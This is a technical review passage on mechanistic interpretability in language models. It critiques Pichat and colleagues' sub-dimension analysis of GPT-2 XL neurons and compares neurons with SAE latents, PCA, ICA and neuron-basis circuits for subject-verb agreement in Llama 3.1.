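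But an average cosine of 0.38 is low only compared with 1. Even unrelated tokens can have a clearly positive cosine, because all embeddings share a component. The same layer-0 pairs averaged between 0.53 and 0.57 in three other embedding models, so the average depends heavily on the embedding table. To interpret it, we would need the average for random pairs of tokens from the same table.

In *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) reported that neighbouring core-tokens become more similar towards the top of the list. Their average cosine similarity reached 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1. Within single neurons the trend was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.10 in layer 0 and 0.13 in layer 1. The correlation was positive in 74% of layer 0 neurons and 81% of layer 1 neurons, and statistically significant in 33% and 40%.

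A neuron that responds to only one direction would also show this trend. Every token that excites it has a component along that direction, and the product of two tokens' components is part of their cosine. Two components of 0.4 add 0.16 to the cosine, and two of 0.6 add 0.36. The tokens that excite the neuron most are therefore more similar to one another, even if they have nothing else in common.

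Pichat and colleagues prefer another explanation. A layer-1 neuron adds up the outputs of many layer-0 neurons, and they suggest that a moderately active token strongly excites only one of the important layer-0 neurons. Two such tokens can therefore have similar activations for unrelated reasons. The most active tokens excite several of these layer-0 neurons at once. Few tokens do this, so those that do tend to be similar.

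### From core-tokens to sub-dimensions

In 2025, Pichat and colleagues tested this idea. They first identified the ten layer-0 neurons with the highest connection weights to each layer-1 neuron. For each of the ten, they collected the core-tokens it shares with the layer-1 neuron. They call such a group a taken-cluster, and it represents one "sub-dimension" of the layer-1 neuron. A layer-1 neuron has fewer than ten clusters if it shares no core-tokens with some of these inputs.

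They then measured how close each core-token $j$ is to each cluster $k$. The score is the average cosine between the token's embedding and the embeddings of the tokens in the cluster:

$$s_{jk} = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k} u_j \cdot u_i = u_j \cdot c_k$$

Here $u_j$ is the token's embedding scaled to length 1, $C_k$ is the set of tokens in the cluster, and $c_k$, the cluster's centre, is the average of their scaled embeddings. The score measures how far the token's embedding points in the direction of $c_k$.

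Pichat and colleagues treat these scores as the token's coordinates in a space inside the neuron. They describe the sub-dimensions as a basis that is linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others) but not orthogonal.

This is compatible with superposition, as they acknowledge, because a neuron that takes part in several features must have some source for its mixture of inputs.

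### Proximity and activation

If the most active tokens belong to several sub-dimensions at once, they should on average be closer to the clusters than less active tokens. Pichat and colleagues tested this on 614 neurons that had at least three clusters of at least six tokens and at least 40 different tokens across their clusters. For each neuron, they compared the ten most active core-tokens with the ten least active.

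| | Ten least active core-tokens | Ten most active core-tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 1.38 | 3.02 |
| Average proximity to the neuron's clusters | 0.399 | 0.427 |

The more active group had the higher proximity in 78.0% of the neurons. The average difference was only 0.0274. It was significant within 22.8% of neurons, compared with the 5% or fewer we would expect by chance. If we draw one token from each group, the one from the more active group has the higher proximity about 62% of the time (Cliff's delta of 0.24). Pichat and colleagues point out that even the least active core-tokens are among the neuron's 100 strongest, which limits how different the groups can be.

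The effect looked much stronger when they averaged 612 neurons with exactly three clusters into one. They averaged the proximities of all the tokens ranked first, then of all those ranked second, and so on. In this average neuron, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between activation and proximity ranged from 0.78 to 0.85 across the three clusters.

Averaging can produce such a high value from a very weak trend. Suppose proximity has a correlation of just 0.1 with activation rank in each neuron, so the trend explains 1% of the variance and the other 99% is independent across neurons. Averaging 612 neurons leaves the trend intact but divides the variance of the rest by 612. The correlation in the average neuron is then 0.93, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.76. The high value shows that there is a trend across neurons, but not that activation largely determines proximity in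 any one of them.

### The principal component analysis

For the PCA, Pichat and colleagues selected the 463 neurons with exactly four clusters of at least six tokens each. They ranked each neuron's core-tokens by activation and its clusters by size, and again averaged across neurons. The resulting table, which they call a "mean neuron", has 100 rows for the token ranks and four columns for the clusters. One entry, for example, is the average proximity of the 90th-ranked tokens to their neurons' largest clusters.

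PCA on this table finds combinations of the four columns, so it returns at most four components, no matter how many features the neurons respond to. PCA on the embeddings or activations themselves can instead recover feature directions, under the conditions found in the toy models.

The first component explained 93.5% of the variance (an eigenvalue of 3.74 out of a total of 4), and the second explained 4.8% (0.19). All four columns correlated positively with the first component. Pichat and colleagues take this as evidence that the sub-dimensions partly converge, and they interpret the second component as the remaining divergence. Because the convergence accounts for far more of the variance than the divergence does, they conclude that a neuron is less polysemantic than a list of its tokens suggests.

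An eigenvalue of 3.74 means that the four columns rise and fall together. If every pair of columns had the same correlation $\rho$, the largest eigenvalue would be $1 + 3\rho$, so 3.74 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.91. But showing that the basis is non-orthogonal requires a statement about the angles between the sub-dimensions.

### Correlated coordinates and the angle between axes

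Coordinates along two perpendicular axes can correlate perfectly, because correlation describes where the points lie rather than the angle between the axes. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) have identical horizontal and vertical coordinates.

Directions that are not orthogonal can also give uncorrelated scores. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. The four points (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have dot products of 1, −1, 0 and 0 with the first direction and 0, 0, 1 and −1 with the second, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is zero.

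Both cases follow from the general formula. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the scaled token embeddings, the correlation between the scores for clusters $k$ and $l$ is

$$\frac{c_k^\top \Sigma\, c_l}{\sqrt{(c_k^\top \Sigma\, c_k)(c_l^\top \Sigma\, c_l)}}$$

If the tokens vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the cosine of the angle between the centres. A neuron's core-tokens are very unlikely to vary equally, because Pichat and colleagues selected them for exciting the same neuron. The researchers could have measured the angles directly by calculating the cosines between the four centres.

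If the basis is not orthogonal, the scores also differ from the token's coordinates in that basis. Suppose two centres have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. A token that lies along the first centre has the coordinates (1, 0), but its scores are 1 and 0.8. A token with high scores on several sub-dimensions may therefore belong to only one of them, which resembles the others.

The clusters form a basis in only a limited sense. Four directions span a subspace of at most four dimensions in the 1,600-dimensional embedding space, and the 100 core-tokens may not lie within it. Linear independence is also a weak requirement, because four vectors in so many dimensions are almost always independent, even if they are nearly parallel. The exceptions are unusual cases, such as two clusters containing exactly the same tokens.

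### An average of 463 neurons

Averaging could have produced the high correlations. Proximity tends to rise slightly with activation. If it does so for all four clusters, then all four columns of the average table rise from the first rank to the last, while the differences between clusters within each neuron largely cancel out.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that within each neuron the proximity to each cluster has a correlation of 0.15 with activation rank, and that the remaining variation is unrelated from neuron to neuron. The table below gives two versions of this calculation. In the first, the proximities to the four clusters are independent apart from the trend. In the second, the neuron's tokens divide equally among four orthogonal clusters, so a token close to one cluster is far from the other three.

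| Assumption about each neuron | Correlation between two proximities in one neuron | In the average of 463 neurons | First eigenvalue of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent apart from the trend | 0.02 | 0.91 | 3.74 |
| Each token in one of four orthogonal clusters, plus the trend | −0.30 | 0.89 | 3.66 |

The first version reproduces the reported eigenvalue. In the second, averaging turns a clear negative correlation within each neuron into a strong positive one. The analysis therefore could not have detected orthogonal clusters even if every neuron had them.

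The assumed correlation of 0.15 is plausible. If the trend is linear, the Cliff's delta of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.14, although the delta comes from a different selection of neurons and uses proximities averaged over all of a neuron's clusters. With a correlation of 0.10, the first version would still give an eigenvalue of 3.47.

Pichat and colleagues recognise that averaging might have created the pattern, so they show the PCA plots of several individual neurons and report that these confirm the main trends. This is the right way to test for this, but they don't state how they chose the neurons or how many of the 463 follow the pattern. The individual plots still show correlations between scores, so they don't resolve the objection about angles.

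### The second component

The description of the second component is inconsistent. Pichat and colleagues number the clusters from largest to smallest, so sub-dimension 1 has the most tokens. But when they interpret the plot, they contrast the larger clusters with sub-dimension 1, which they describe as having fewer tokens. They then write that sub-dimension 4 is separate from the rest and that sub-dimensions 1 and 2 nearly coincide.

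"Sub-dimension 1" may be a mistake for "sub-dimension 4", which would fit the later remark that the negative side of the axis contains three of the four clusters, including the largest ones. Or the paper may number the clusters from smallest to largest, as it does in the analysis of 612 neurons. Sub-dimension 1 would then be the smallest, but the remark that sub-dimension 4 stands apart would no longer fit a contrast between one small cluster and three larger ones.

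They also call sub-dimension 4 "relatively orthogonal" to the others on the plot, but the second component's eigenvalue is only 0.19, so no two arrows on such a plot can be as much as 40 degrees apart. For example, three columns with correlations of about 0.97 with one another and 0.86 with the fourth would produce all the reported values, and the fourth arrow would then be about 31 degrees from the others.

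If the second component does separate small clusters from large ones, the reason may be statistical. An average over six tokens is noisier than an average over 20, so proximity to the smallest cluster will correlate less with proximity to the other three, even if all four clusters come from the same category.

### Shared directions and self-similarity

The component that all token embeddings share can also make the proximities rise and fall together, because some tokens point more strongly in the shared direction than others. If every cluster centre has a component of 0.45 along that direction, a token with a component of 0.6 gains 0.27 in its proximity to each cluster, while a token with 0.3 gains only 0.135. The first token then looks closer to all the clusters, regardless of its meaning. If the shared component added the same amount to every cosine, it would raise the average proximities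 but not their correlations.

The neuron's read direction has a similar effect. Core-tokens tend to align partly with it, and so do the centres of their clusters. A token that activates the neuron more strongly will therefore usually be closer to every cluster. This would produce the same first component whether the neuron had one feature or four, so the component may largely reflect activation.

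A token's similarity to itself may also bias the results. The taken-clusters consist of core-tokens, so Pichat and colleagues compare many core-tokens with clusters that contain them. They don't state whether they exclude a token's cosine with itself, which is always 1. In a cluster of six tokens with an average cosine of 0.4 between different tokens, including it raises a member's score from 0.4 to 0.5.

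This could account for much of the difference between the active and less active tokens. Suppose a neuron has ten clusters of six tokens. The ten most active core-tokens belong to three clusters each, 30 others belong to one each, and the remaining 60, including the ten least active, belong to none. This neuron meets the selection criteria, and self-similarity alone would give its most active tokens an advantage of 0.03, slightly more than the 0.0274 that Pichat and colleagues found. The example is deliberately extreme, and the bias would be smaller in larger clusters. The bias would still reflect the fact that active tokens belong to more clusters, but that follows from how a neuron adds up its inputs and wouldn't show that the clusters are similar in meaning.

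### The inputs that the clusters leave out

The taken-clusters describe only some of what a layer-1 neuron receives. If $w$ is its read vector, its input before GELU is

$$z = w \cdot \gamma\Big(e + p + A_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{6400} a_i v_i + b_0 + A_1\Big) + b$$

where $\gamma$ is the normalisation step, $e$ is the token embedding and $p$ the position vector. $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the outputs of the attention heads in layers 0 and 1, $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and write vector of layer-0 neuron $i$, and $b_0$ and $b$ are biases. Pichat and colleagues describe a neuron as a weighted sum of the neurons in the previous layer. In a transformer that sum is only one term among several.

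They don't give their formula for the connection weights, but they use OpenAI's data, and the documentation published with OpenAI's code defines one. It multiplies the layer-0 neuron's write vector, the normalisation step's scale factors and the layer-1 neuron's read vector. This measures only the direct route through the residual stream, so it omits anything that layer 0 sends through layer 1's attention heads. It also omits the token embedding, which reaches layer 1 without passing through any layer-0 neuron. A layer-1 neuron can therefore respond to a group of tokens that none of its ten strongest connections would explain.

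A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because the contribution depends on how active the layer-0 neuron is. If the "highest" weights are the most positive ones, the method ignores inhibition. Taken-clusters would then miss both main inputs to neuron 2537 in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, because both have negative signs.

The selection of neurons adds to the uncertainty. The 463 neurons in the PCA make up 7.2% of layer 1, and the 614 in the comparison of active and less active tokens make up 9.6%. Each neuron had to share at least six core-tokens with each of several layer-0 neurons. This requirement favours neurons that mostly pass on responses to single tokens and excludes those that combine many weak inputs or depend on context. Superposition may matter most in the excluded neurons, such as those that respond to word pairs.

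The analysis addresses only one of the four claims about orthogonality, the component claim. It doesn't compare the read vectors of different layer-1 neurons or test whether each feature has its own neuron. The PCA shows that proximities to different clusters rise together in an average neuron, which would happen whether or not the clusters were orthogonal. It therefore doesn't establish that the clusters are not orthogonal, although that may well be true, since groups of tokens that excite the same neuron probably have something in common.

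### Concepts as ranges of activation

In another account, a neuron's different meanings correspond to different activation strengths. For *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) gave several language models texts with known labels, such as news stories about sport, business, technology or world affairs. They found that a neuron's activations for each label form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, often with a different average for each label. They therefore assign each concept a range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of its average.

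To test the ranges, they tried to erase one concept without harming the others. In a version of GPT-2 trained to classify news, they selected half of the neurons in the second-to-last layer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 87 percentage points on the target topic and by about 16 points on the other topics. When they set a neuron to zero only if its activation was within the target topic's range, accuracy fell by 85 points on the target topic and by about 6 on the others. The ranges therefore carry some information about the concept.

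But the ranges overlap heavily. For news topics in GPT-2, the distributions of two concepts overlapped by less than a quarter in only 23% of cases, and by more than three quarters in 24%. Even two concepts whose averages were two standard deviations apart would not count as separate by this definition, because one's range would cover about 69% of the other's activations.

Haider and colleagues also use "neuron" for a coordinate of a layer's hidden state, here the residual stream, rather than for an MLP neuron. The architecture gives these coordinates no special role, so bell-shaped distributions would probably appear along most other directions too. We would expect a bell shape when a coordinate adds up many small contributions. A coordinate dedicated to one sparse feature would instead be close to zero on most inputs and large on a few.

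The account fits early layers worst. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the distributions for different news topics largely coincided in the first layers and began to separate only around layers 5 and 6. This may be partly because early layers represent simpler properties than an article's topic. But Pichat and colleagues, who work with individual tokens, report something similar for the MLP neurons in layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL. The tokens of one sub-dimension don't occupy a continuous range of activation in these layers, and different groups are mixed together, though somewhat less among the most active tokens. We can therefore infer little about which of an early neuron's meanings is present from how strongly it fires.

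### A more direct test

A better test of the component claim would measure the angles between the clusters and compare them with suitable controls. It should start with a random sample of the 6,400 layer-1 neurons. For each sampled neuron, researchers could calculate how much every term in its input, including the embedding and the attention heads, contributes to the variation in $z$, and report the share that layer-0 neurons explain. They would then form clusters from the layer-0 neurons that contribute most, whether the connection is positive or negative. They should choose the clusters using one half of the text and measure them on the other half.

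Researchers should subtract the average embedding of the whole vocabulary before calculating any angle. Suppose the average cosine is 0.5 between tokens in the same cluster and 0.4 between tokens in different clusters, and the shared component contributes 0.3 to both. The ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster similarity is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, or an angle of 37 degrees. Without the shared component, the ratio is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, or 60 degrees.

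The cosine between two centres needs a further correction, because small clusters look more nearly orthogonal than they are. Imagine that we draw two separate clusters of six tokens from one category, in which any two tokens have a cosine of 0.2 after centring. The true angle is zero, but the expected cosine between the two centres is only about 0.6, because each centre also contains the peculiarities of its six tokens. An estimate that avoids this is

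$$\cos\theta_{kl} \approx \frac{B_{kl}}{\sqrt{W_k W_l}}$$

where $B_{kl}$ is the average cosine between a token from cluster $k$ and a different token from cluster $l$, and $W_k$ is the average cosine between two different tokens in cluster $k$. In the example all three averages are 0.2, so the estimate is correctly 1. No token is ever compared with itself, which also removes the self-similarity bias. If $W_k$ is close to zero, the tokens in the cluster have no common direction, and the cluster can't serve as an axis at all.

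These angles would have to differ from those between random clusters. For each neuron, researchers could draw random groups of the same sizes from the same 100 core-tokens, matched for activation. If the random groups are as far apart as the taken-clusters, the layer-0 neurons don't divide the tokens into meaningful components. If the taken-clusters are further apart than the random groups but their angles are still clearly below 90 degrees, this would support the non-orthogonal basis that Pichat and colleagues propose, whereas angles near 90 degrees would contradict it.

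The whole procedure should also be run on a model that keeps GPT-2 XL's trained embeddings but has random weights everywhere else, like one of Heap and colleagues' controls. Random neurons also have core-tokens and share some of them with their strongest inputs. Any pattern that also appears in this model comes from the embeddings or the selection method, not from what the neurons have learned.

Token embeddings can't represent context, so a second version should use the vectors that layer-1 neurons actually read. Gurnee and colleagues describe a basic way to do this: take the texts that strongly activate a neuron, then cluster them by the residual stream just before the MLP block. "Security" after "social" and "security" after "national" would then count as two items. People would still need to judge whether the clusters are unrelated or facets of one meaning, preferably without knowing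 which clusters are random.

Finally, researchers could silence one layer-0 neuron at a time. If its taken-cluster is a real component of the layer-1 neuron, the layer-1 neuron's response to those tokens should fall much more than its response to other tokens.

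## Comparisons of neurons with other sets of directions

If features lie along the neuron axes, neurons should be easier to explain than other directions in the same layer, and a given behaviour should depend on relatively few neurons. Neurons scored worse than other directions in explanation tests, most of them from 2023, but a 2026 causal test of the second prediction was much more favourable to neurons.

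### Scoring an explanation automatically

The activations that Pichat and colleagues analysed come from an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the method in *Automated Interpretability*. An explainer model receives the texts that activate a neuron most, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation. A simulator model then uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some test texts. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

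A polysemantic neuron should score badly, because no short explanation covers everything it responds to. But a neuron can also score badly because the explainer missed a simple pattern. OpenAI found that more capable explainers raised the average score, and that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. The scores are therefore better for comparing sets of directions than for estimating how many neurons are monosemantic.

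The choice of test texts also affects the score. Most neurons fire rarely, so random texts contain few activations to predict. OpenAI therefore reported a "top-and-random" score as well, which mixes random texts with texts that activate the neuron strongly. This mixture can hide polysemanticity. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on one phrase, which occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and at strength 3 on 1% of all other tokens, but its explanation mentions only the phrase. The correlation would be about 0.95 on ten 64-token texts, five of which contain the phrase once. It would be only about 0.32 on random text, because 99% of the neuron's activations there occur on other tokens.

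*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied stricter tests to the same explanations, checking whether a neuron fires on all texts that refer to the stated concept and on no others, and whether the concept affects the model's output through that neuron. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal role their explanations implied.

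According to Atkinson and Feucht, the scores were generally low and fell with depth, so neurons in the earliest layers were the easiest to explain. This is weak evidence for the alignment claim because early neurons depend heavily on the current token, and Heap and colleagues found that even latents from random transformers score well when each token always enters the network as the same vector.

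### Directions chosen for their explanations

OpenAI also searched for directions that are easier to explain than neurons. The search starts with a random direction in activation space. GPT-4 explains it, the simulator predicts activations from the explanation, and the researchers adjust the direction so that its true activations correlate better with the predictions. They then repeat the process with a new explanation.

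In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, about a fifth of the way through the model, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Only about 1.5% of the neurons scored at least as high as the directions' average, though they did so without any search.

The comparison is uneven because the search maximises the directions' scores, while nobody selected the neurons for theirs. When the simulator's predictions are held fixed, adjusting the direction is equivalent to fitting a linear probe for the explanation, and a probe can succeed even if the model never uses the direction it finds. The result shows that layer 10 has easily explained directions away from the neuron axes, but it doesn't show that they are the model's features.

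The neurons' low average is still hard to reconcile with the idea that most neurons in the layer each represent one easily recognisable property. Either many neurons mix features, or they represent features that GPT-4 could not describe.

### Sparse autoencoders, PCA and ICA in the residual stream

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same scoring procedure to compare the directions found by sparse autoencoders with four other sets. They worked mainly with the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and their autoencoders had twice as many latents as the stream had dimensions. The other sets were random directions, the stream's own coordinates, and the directions found by PCA and by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations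 are statistically independent of one another. They scored 150 directions from each set.

The autoencoder latents scored far better than the alternatives in early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder offered hardly any improvement.

The individual early-layer scores are more modest than this suggests. The first five latents in the layer-1 dictionary, in an arbitrary order, were:

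| GPT-4's description of the latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

They average about 0.31. The highest-scoring latent is polysemantic according to its description, so a high score does not guarantee a single feature.

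The poor result for the "default basis" has little bearing on whether features align with MLP neurons, because that basis consists of the residual stream's coordinates, and there is no architectural reason to expect features there. The comparison with PCA is more relevant, because it shows that orthogonal directions of high variance are not the most interpretable ones, even in early layers. We would expect this if a layer has more features than dimensions, but also if it has fewer features than dimensions and those features are correlated or have similar variances.

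The choice of which directions to score can also affect such comparisons. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a LessWrong post that used OpenAI's procedure, scored only the first 40 to 150 directions on each method's list because scoring is expensive. The order of neurons is arbitrary, but PCA lists the directions with the most variance first, so the average PCA score does not describe a typical component.

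Cunningham and colleagues also compared the causal effects of sparse latents and principal components. In layer 11 of the larger model, they replaced some of a sentence's activations with those from the same sentence with a different name. They needed to change fewer sparse latents than principal components to move the model's prediction a given distance towards the new name. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not just from having more directions.

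### A layer of 512 neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared actual MLP neurons with the latents of sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with one layer and 512 ReLU neurons. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the detailed analysis covers one with 4,096, eight times the number of neurons.

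Bricken and colleagues argue that the typical latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary is interpretable, and they closely examine several that do not correspond to any neuron. If most of these latents are separate features of the model, the layer must be in superposition, because it has only 512 dimensions. This argument comes close to providing the feature count that a strict demonstration of superposition requires. But the researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger one can split a broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of interpretable latents is not a reliable count of features.

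Because the model has only one layer, its neurons act on lightly processed tokens, as neurons in layer 0 of GPT-2 XL do, but they also produce the output used for the final prediction. We cannot tell which of these two roles is responsible for the mixed neurons.

Bricken and colleagues also give a reason for polysemantic neurons that has nothing to do with a shortage of dimensions. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always has to guess between two. The average losses under cross-entropy, the measure used to train language models, are

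$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The polysemantic neuron is better, even though a single neuron that is either on or off cannot represent overlapping directions. Both solutions have a loss of exactly one half under squared error on the predicted probabilities, so the polysemantic neuron's advantage comes from the training objective.

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. A polysemantic early neuron may therefore exist because roughly distinguishing two groups of tokens reduces the loss more than perfectly detecting one token would.

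### Circuits made of neurons

A different kind of test counts how many directions a behaviour depends on. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this test to compare neurons with SAE latents. Their main model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 in total.

The task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. The sentences followed four templates, some of which put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They measured performance as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect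 one.

A circuit $C$ is a set of nodes, each of which is one neuron (or one latent) at one token position. To test a circuit, the researchers run the model with every node outside it fixed at its average activation. They also do the reverse, fixing the circuit's nodes and leaving the others free. If $m(M)$ is the performance of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the performance with all nodes fixed, then

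$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\overline{C}$ contains all the nodes outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0.4 with everything fixed. If the circuit alone achieves 3.64, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model achieves 0.76 without it, the completeness is 0.1. Both measures are necessary because a model may perform the same calculation in two places. A circuit containing one copy would be faithful, but removing it would do little harm.

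The researchers could not test every possible circuit, so they estimated each node's contribution and kept the nodes with the highest estimates. They first used integrated gradients. This method moves a node's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence, and averages how strongly performance responds at each step. The node's score is this average multiplied by the total change in activation.

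With this method, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. Earlier work on circuits had used MLP outputs as the "neurons" in comparisons with SAE latents.

The distinction matters because each neuron writes to all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output, which is a vector in the residual stream. If a neuron's write vector resembles a random direction, its largest 500 or so coordinates hold only about half of its squared length. A behaviour that depends on a single neuron can therefore look widely distributed when we describe it by output coordinates. Arora and colleagues attribute the 100-fold difference to the privileged basis that the nonlinearity creates. Comparing neurons with randomly rotated directions in the same activation space would test that explanation more directly.

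### How neurons drew level with SAE latents

When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Using a second attribution method, RelP, eliminated the difference. RelP estimates contributions in a simplified copy of the model that holds several quantities, including attention patterns and normalisation scale factors, fixed at their values for the current input. This copy is almost linear, so RelP needs only one gradient calculation, whereas integrated gradients needed ten.

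Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums together, which requires a further correction. If the sums are 3 and 4, their product is 12. Multiplying each sum by its own gradient gives 3 × 4 and 4 × 3, which add up to 24. RelP halves the gradients so that the contributions add up to 12.

The simplified model only helps to choose the circuit, and the tests use the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to SAE latents. Neuron circuits were also competitive with SAE circuits in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and using a wider SAE made little difference.

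Selecting nodes by estimated contribution gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, so the gap in the first experiment came partly from the attribution method. A better method might still find smaller circuits for either kind of node.

The comparison also gives the SAEs an advantage. An SAE does not reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, and the part it misses is the error term. Arora and colleagues followed earlier practice and allowed error terms into the SAE circuits. Each error term counts as one node, even though it is an entire unexplained vector. Neurons need no error term because together they are exactly what the MLP block computes.

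### Small circuits of polysemantic neurons

A circuit can be small even if its neurons are polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer in which each neuron combines a Python feature with a romance feature. In that layer, a task that depends on one Python feature needs only one neuron. Sentences about parents and secretaries test only a tiny part of what a neuron may respond to. The small circuits are therefore evidence that features are concentrated on few neurons, which the alignment claim requires, but not that those neurons have no other features.

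The neurons in one of the agreement circuits illustrate the difference. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 is strongly negative on plural subjects in English, which is useful for the task. When it is positive, it seems to respond less cleanly to plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Neuron 13476 in layer 30 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural words in other languages. Both neurons relate to grammatical number, so they might count as faceted. But unlike GELU neurons, these gated neurons can take large values of either sign, and each sign may need its own explanation.

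Another neuron shows how hard it can be to judge whether a neuron is polysemantic. On a set of addition problems, neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes mainly when the sum ends in 7, and its contribution separates those sums from the others with an AUC of 0.99. Its automatic description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents. Someone who saw only these two contexts might call the neuron polysemantic, although "a number ending in 7" describes both.

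Arora and colleagues can reply that the same objection applies to SAE latents, which can also be polysemantic. A larger dictionary may split one feature among several latents, and a general latent may stop firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Their comparison shows that neurons do no worse than SAE latents on this task, but it doesn't show how many neurons in the model represent a single feature.

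Paired sentences make the circuits smaller in another way. A neuron that marks a word as the subject may fire equally on "parent" and "parents". Its activation does not change between the paired sentences, so it scores zero and is left out of the circuit. The model still needs this information, but it gets it during the test because the neuron is fixed at its average activation.

To check whether the result depended on sentence pairs, Arora and colleagues repeated the selection using only the original sentences, measuring each activation's contribution relative to zero instead of the paired sentence. Neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives. The overall result also held when they set the nodes outside the circuit to zero, which removes the information that average activations would supply.

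This answers much of the objection, but the measure of success was still the difference between two verb forms, so anything that raises "is" and "are" equally cancels out. The circuits therefore explain why the model predicts a singular or plural verb, but not why it predicts a verb at that point.

A circuit can also have few neurons but many connections. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. The circuit for closing strings in the weight-sparse transformer had nine connections, although that model was much smaller and the task was simpler.

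### Early neurons in the circuits

Arora and colleagues do not break down faithfulness by layer, so their main result is not specific to early layers. The most influential MLP activations were spread fairly evenly through the model, while the most influential MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers. But in their list of the top neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the earliest neuron is in layer 12, so the strongest evidence for this task concerns neurons in the middle and late layers.

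A case study gives a better view of the early ones. The researchers asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups. Seven of the 23 are in layers 0 to 5:

| Layer | Neuron | Group | Automatic description or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
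| 0 | 9296 | State | Specific to English |
| 0 | 12136 | Dallas | Primarily Houston |
| 2 | 5246 | State | Several languages |
| 3 | 14335 | Capital | Specific to English |
| 4 | 604 | State | Broader meaning |
| 4 | 13489 | Capital | Several languages |
| 5 | 8659 | Dallas | Various places in Texas |

Both neurons in the "Dallas" group are in early layers. Multiplying their activations by a constant changed the model's top answer, so they have a causal role. Neither detects only Dallas, and they look more like neurons for Texan places. If their descriptions are complete, that would make them faceted rather than polysemantic. The "state" group, half of which is in early layers, was the only one of the six groups for which this multiplication did not change the top answer.

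The evidence is limited because it comes from one question, and the researchers chose both the neurons and the strength of the intervention. They also excluded 12 neurons, including one in layer 2 and one in layer 5, that appeared at many token positions in every circuit they traced. Such neurons could serve a general function, but they are not detectors for rare features.

### Features as groups of neurons

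Between one feature per neuron and directions with no relation to the neurons lies the possibility that each feature uses a small group of neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They collect a layer's activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

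$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0$$

Each column of $Z$ describes a feature as a combination of neurons, and each column of $Y$ gives the strengths of the features at one token. These strengths cannot be negative, so features can be added but not subtracted. After each update, the method keeps only the largest entries in each column of $Z$ and sets the rest to zero, which limits each feature to a small group of neurons.

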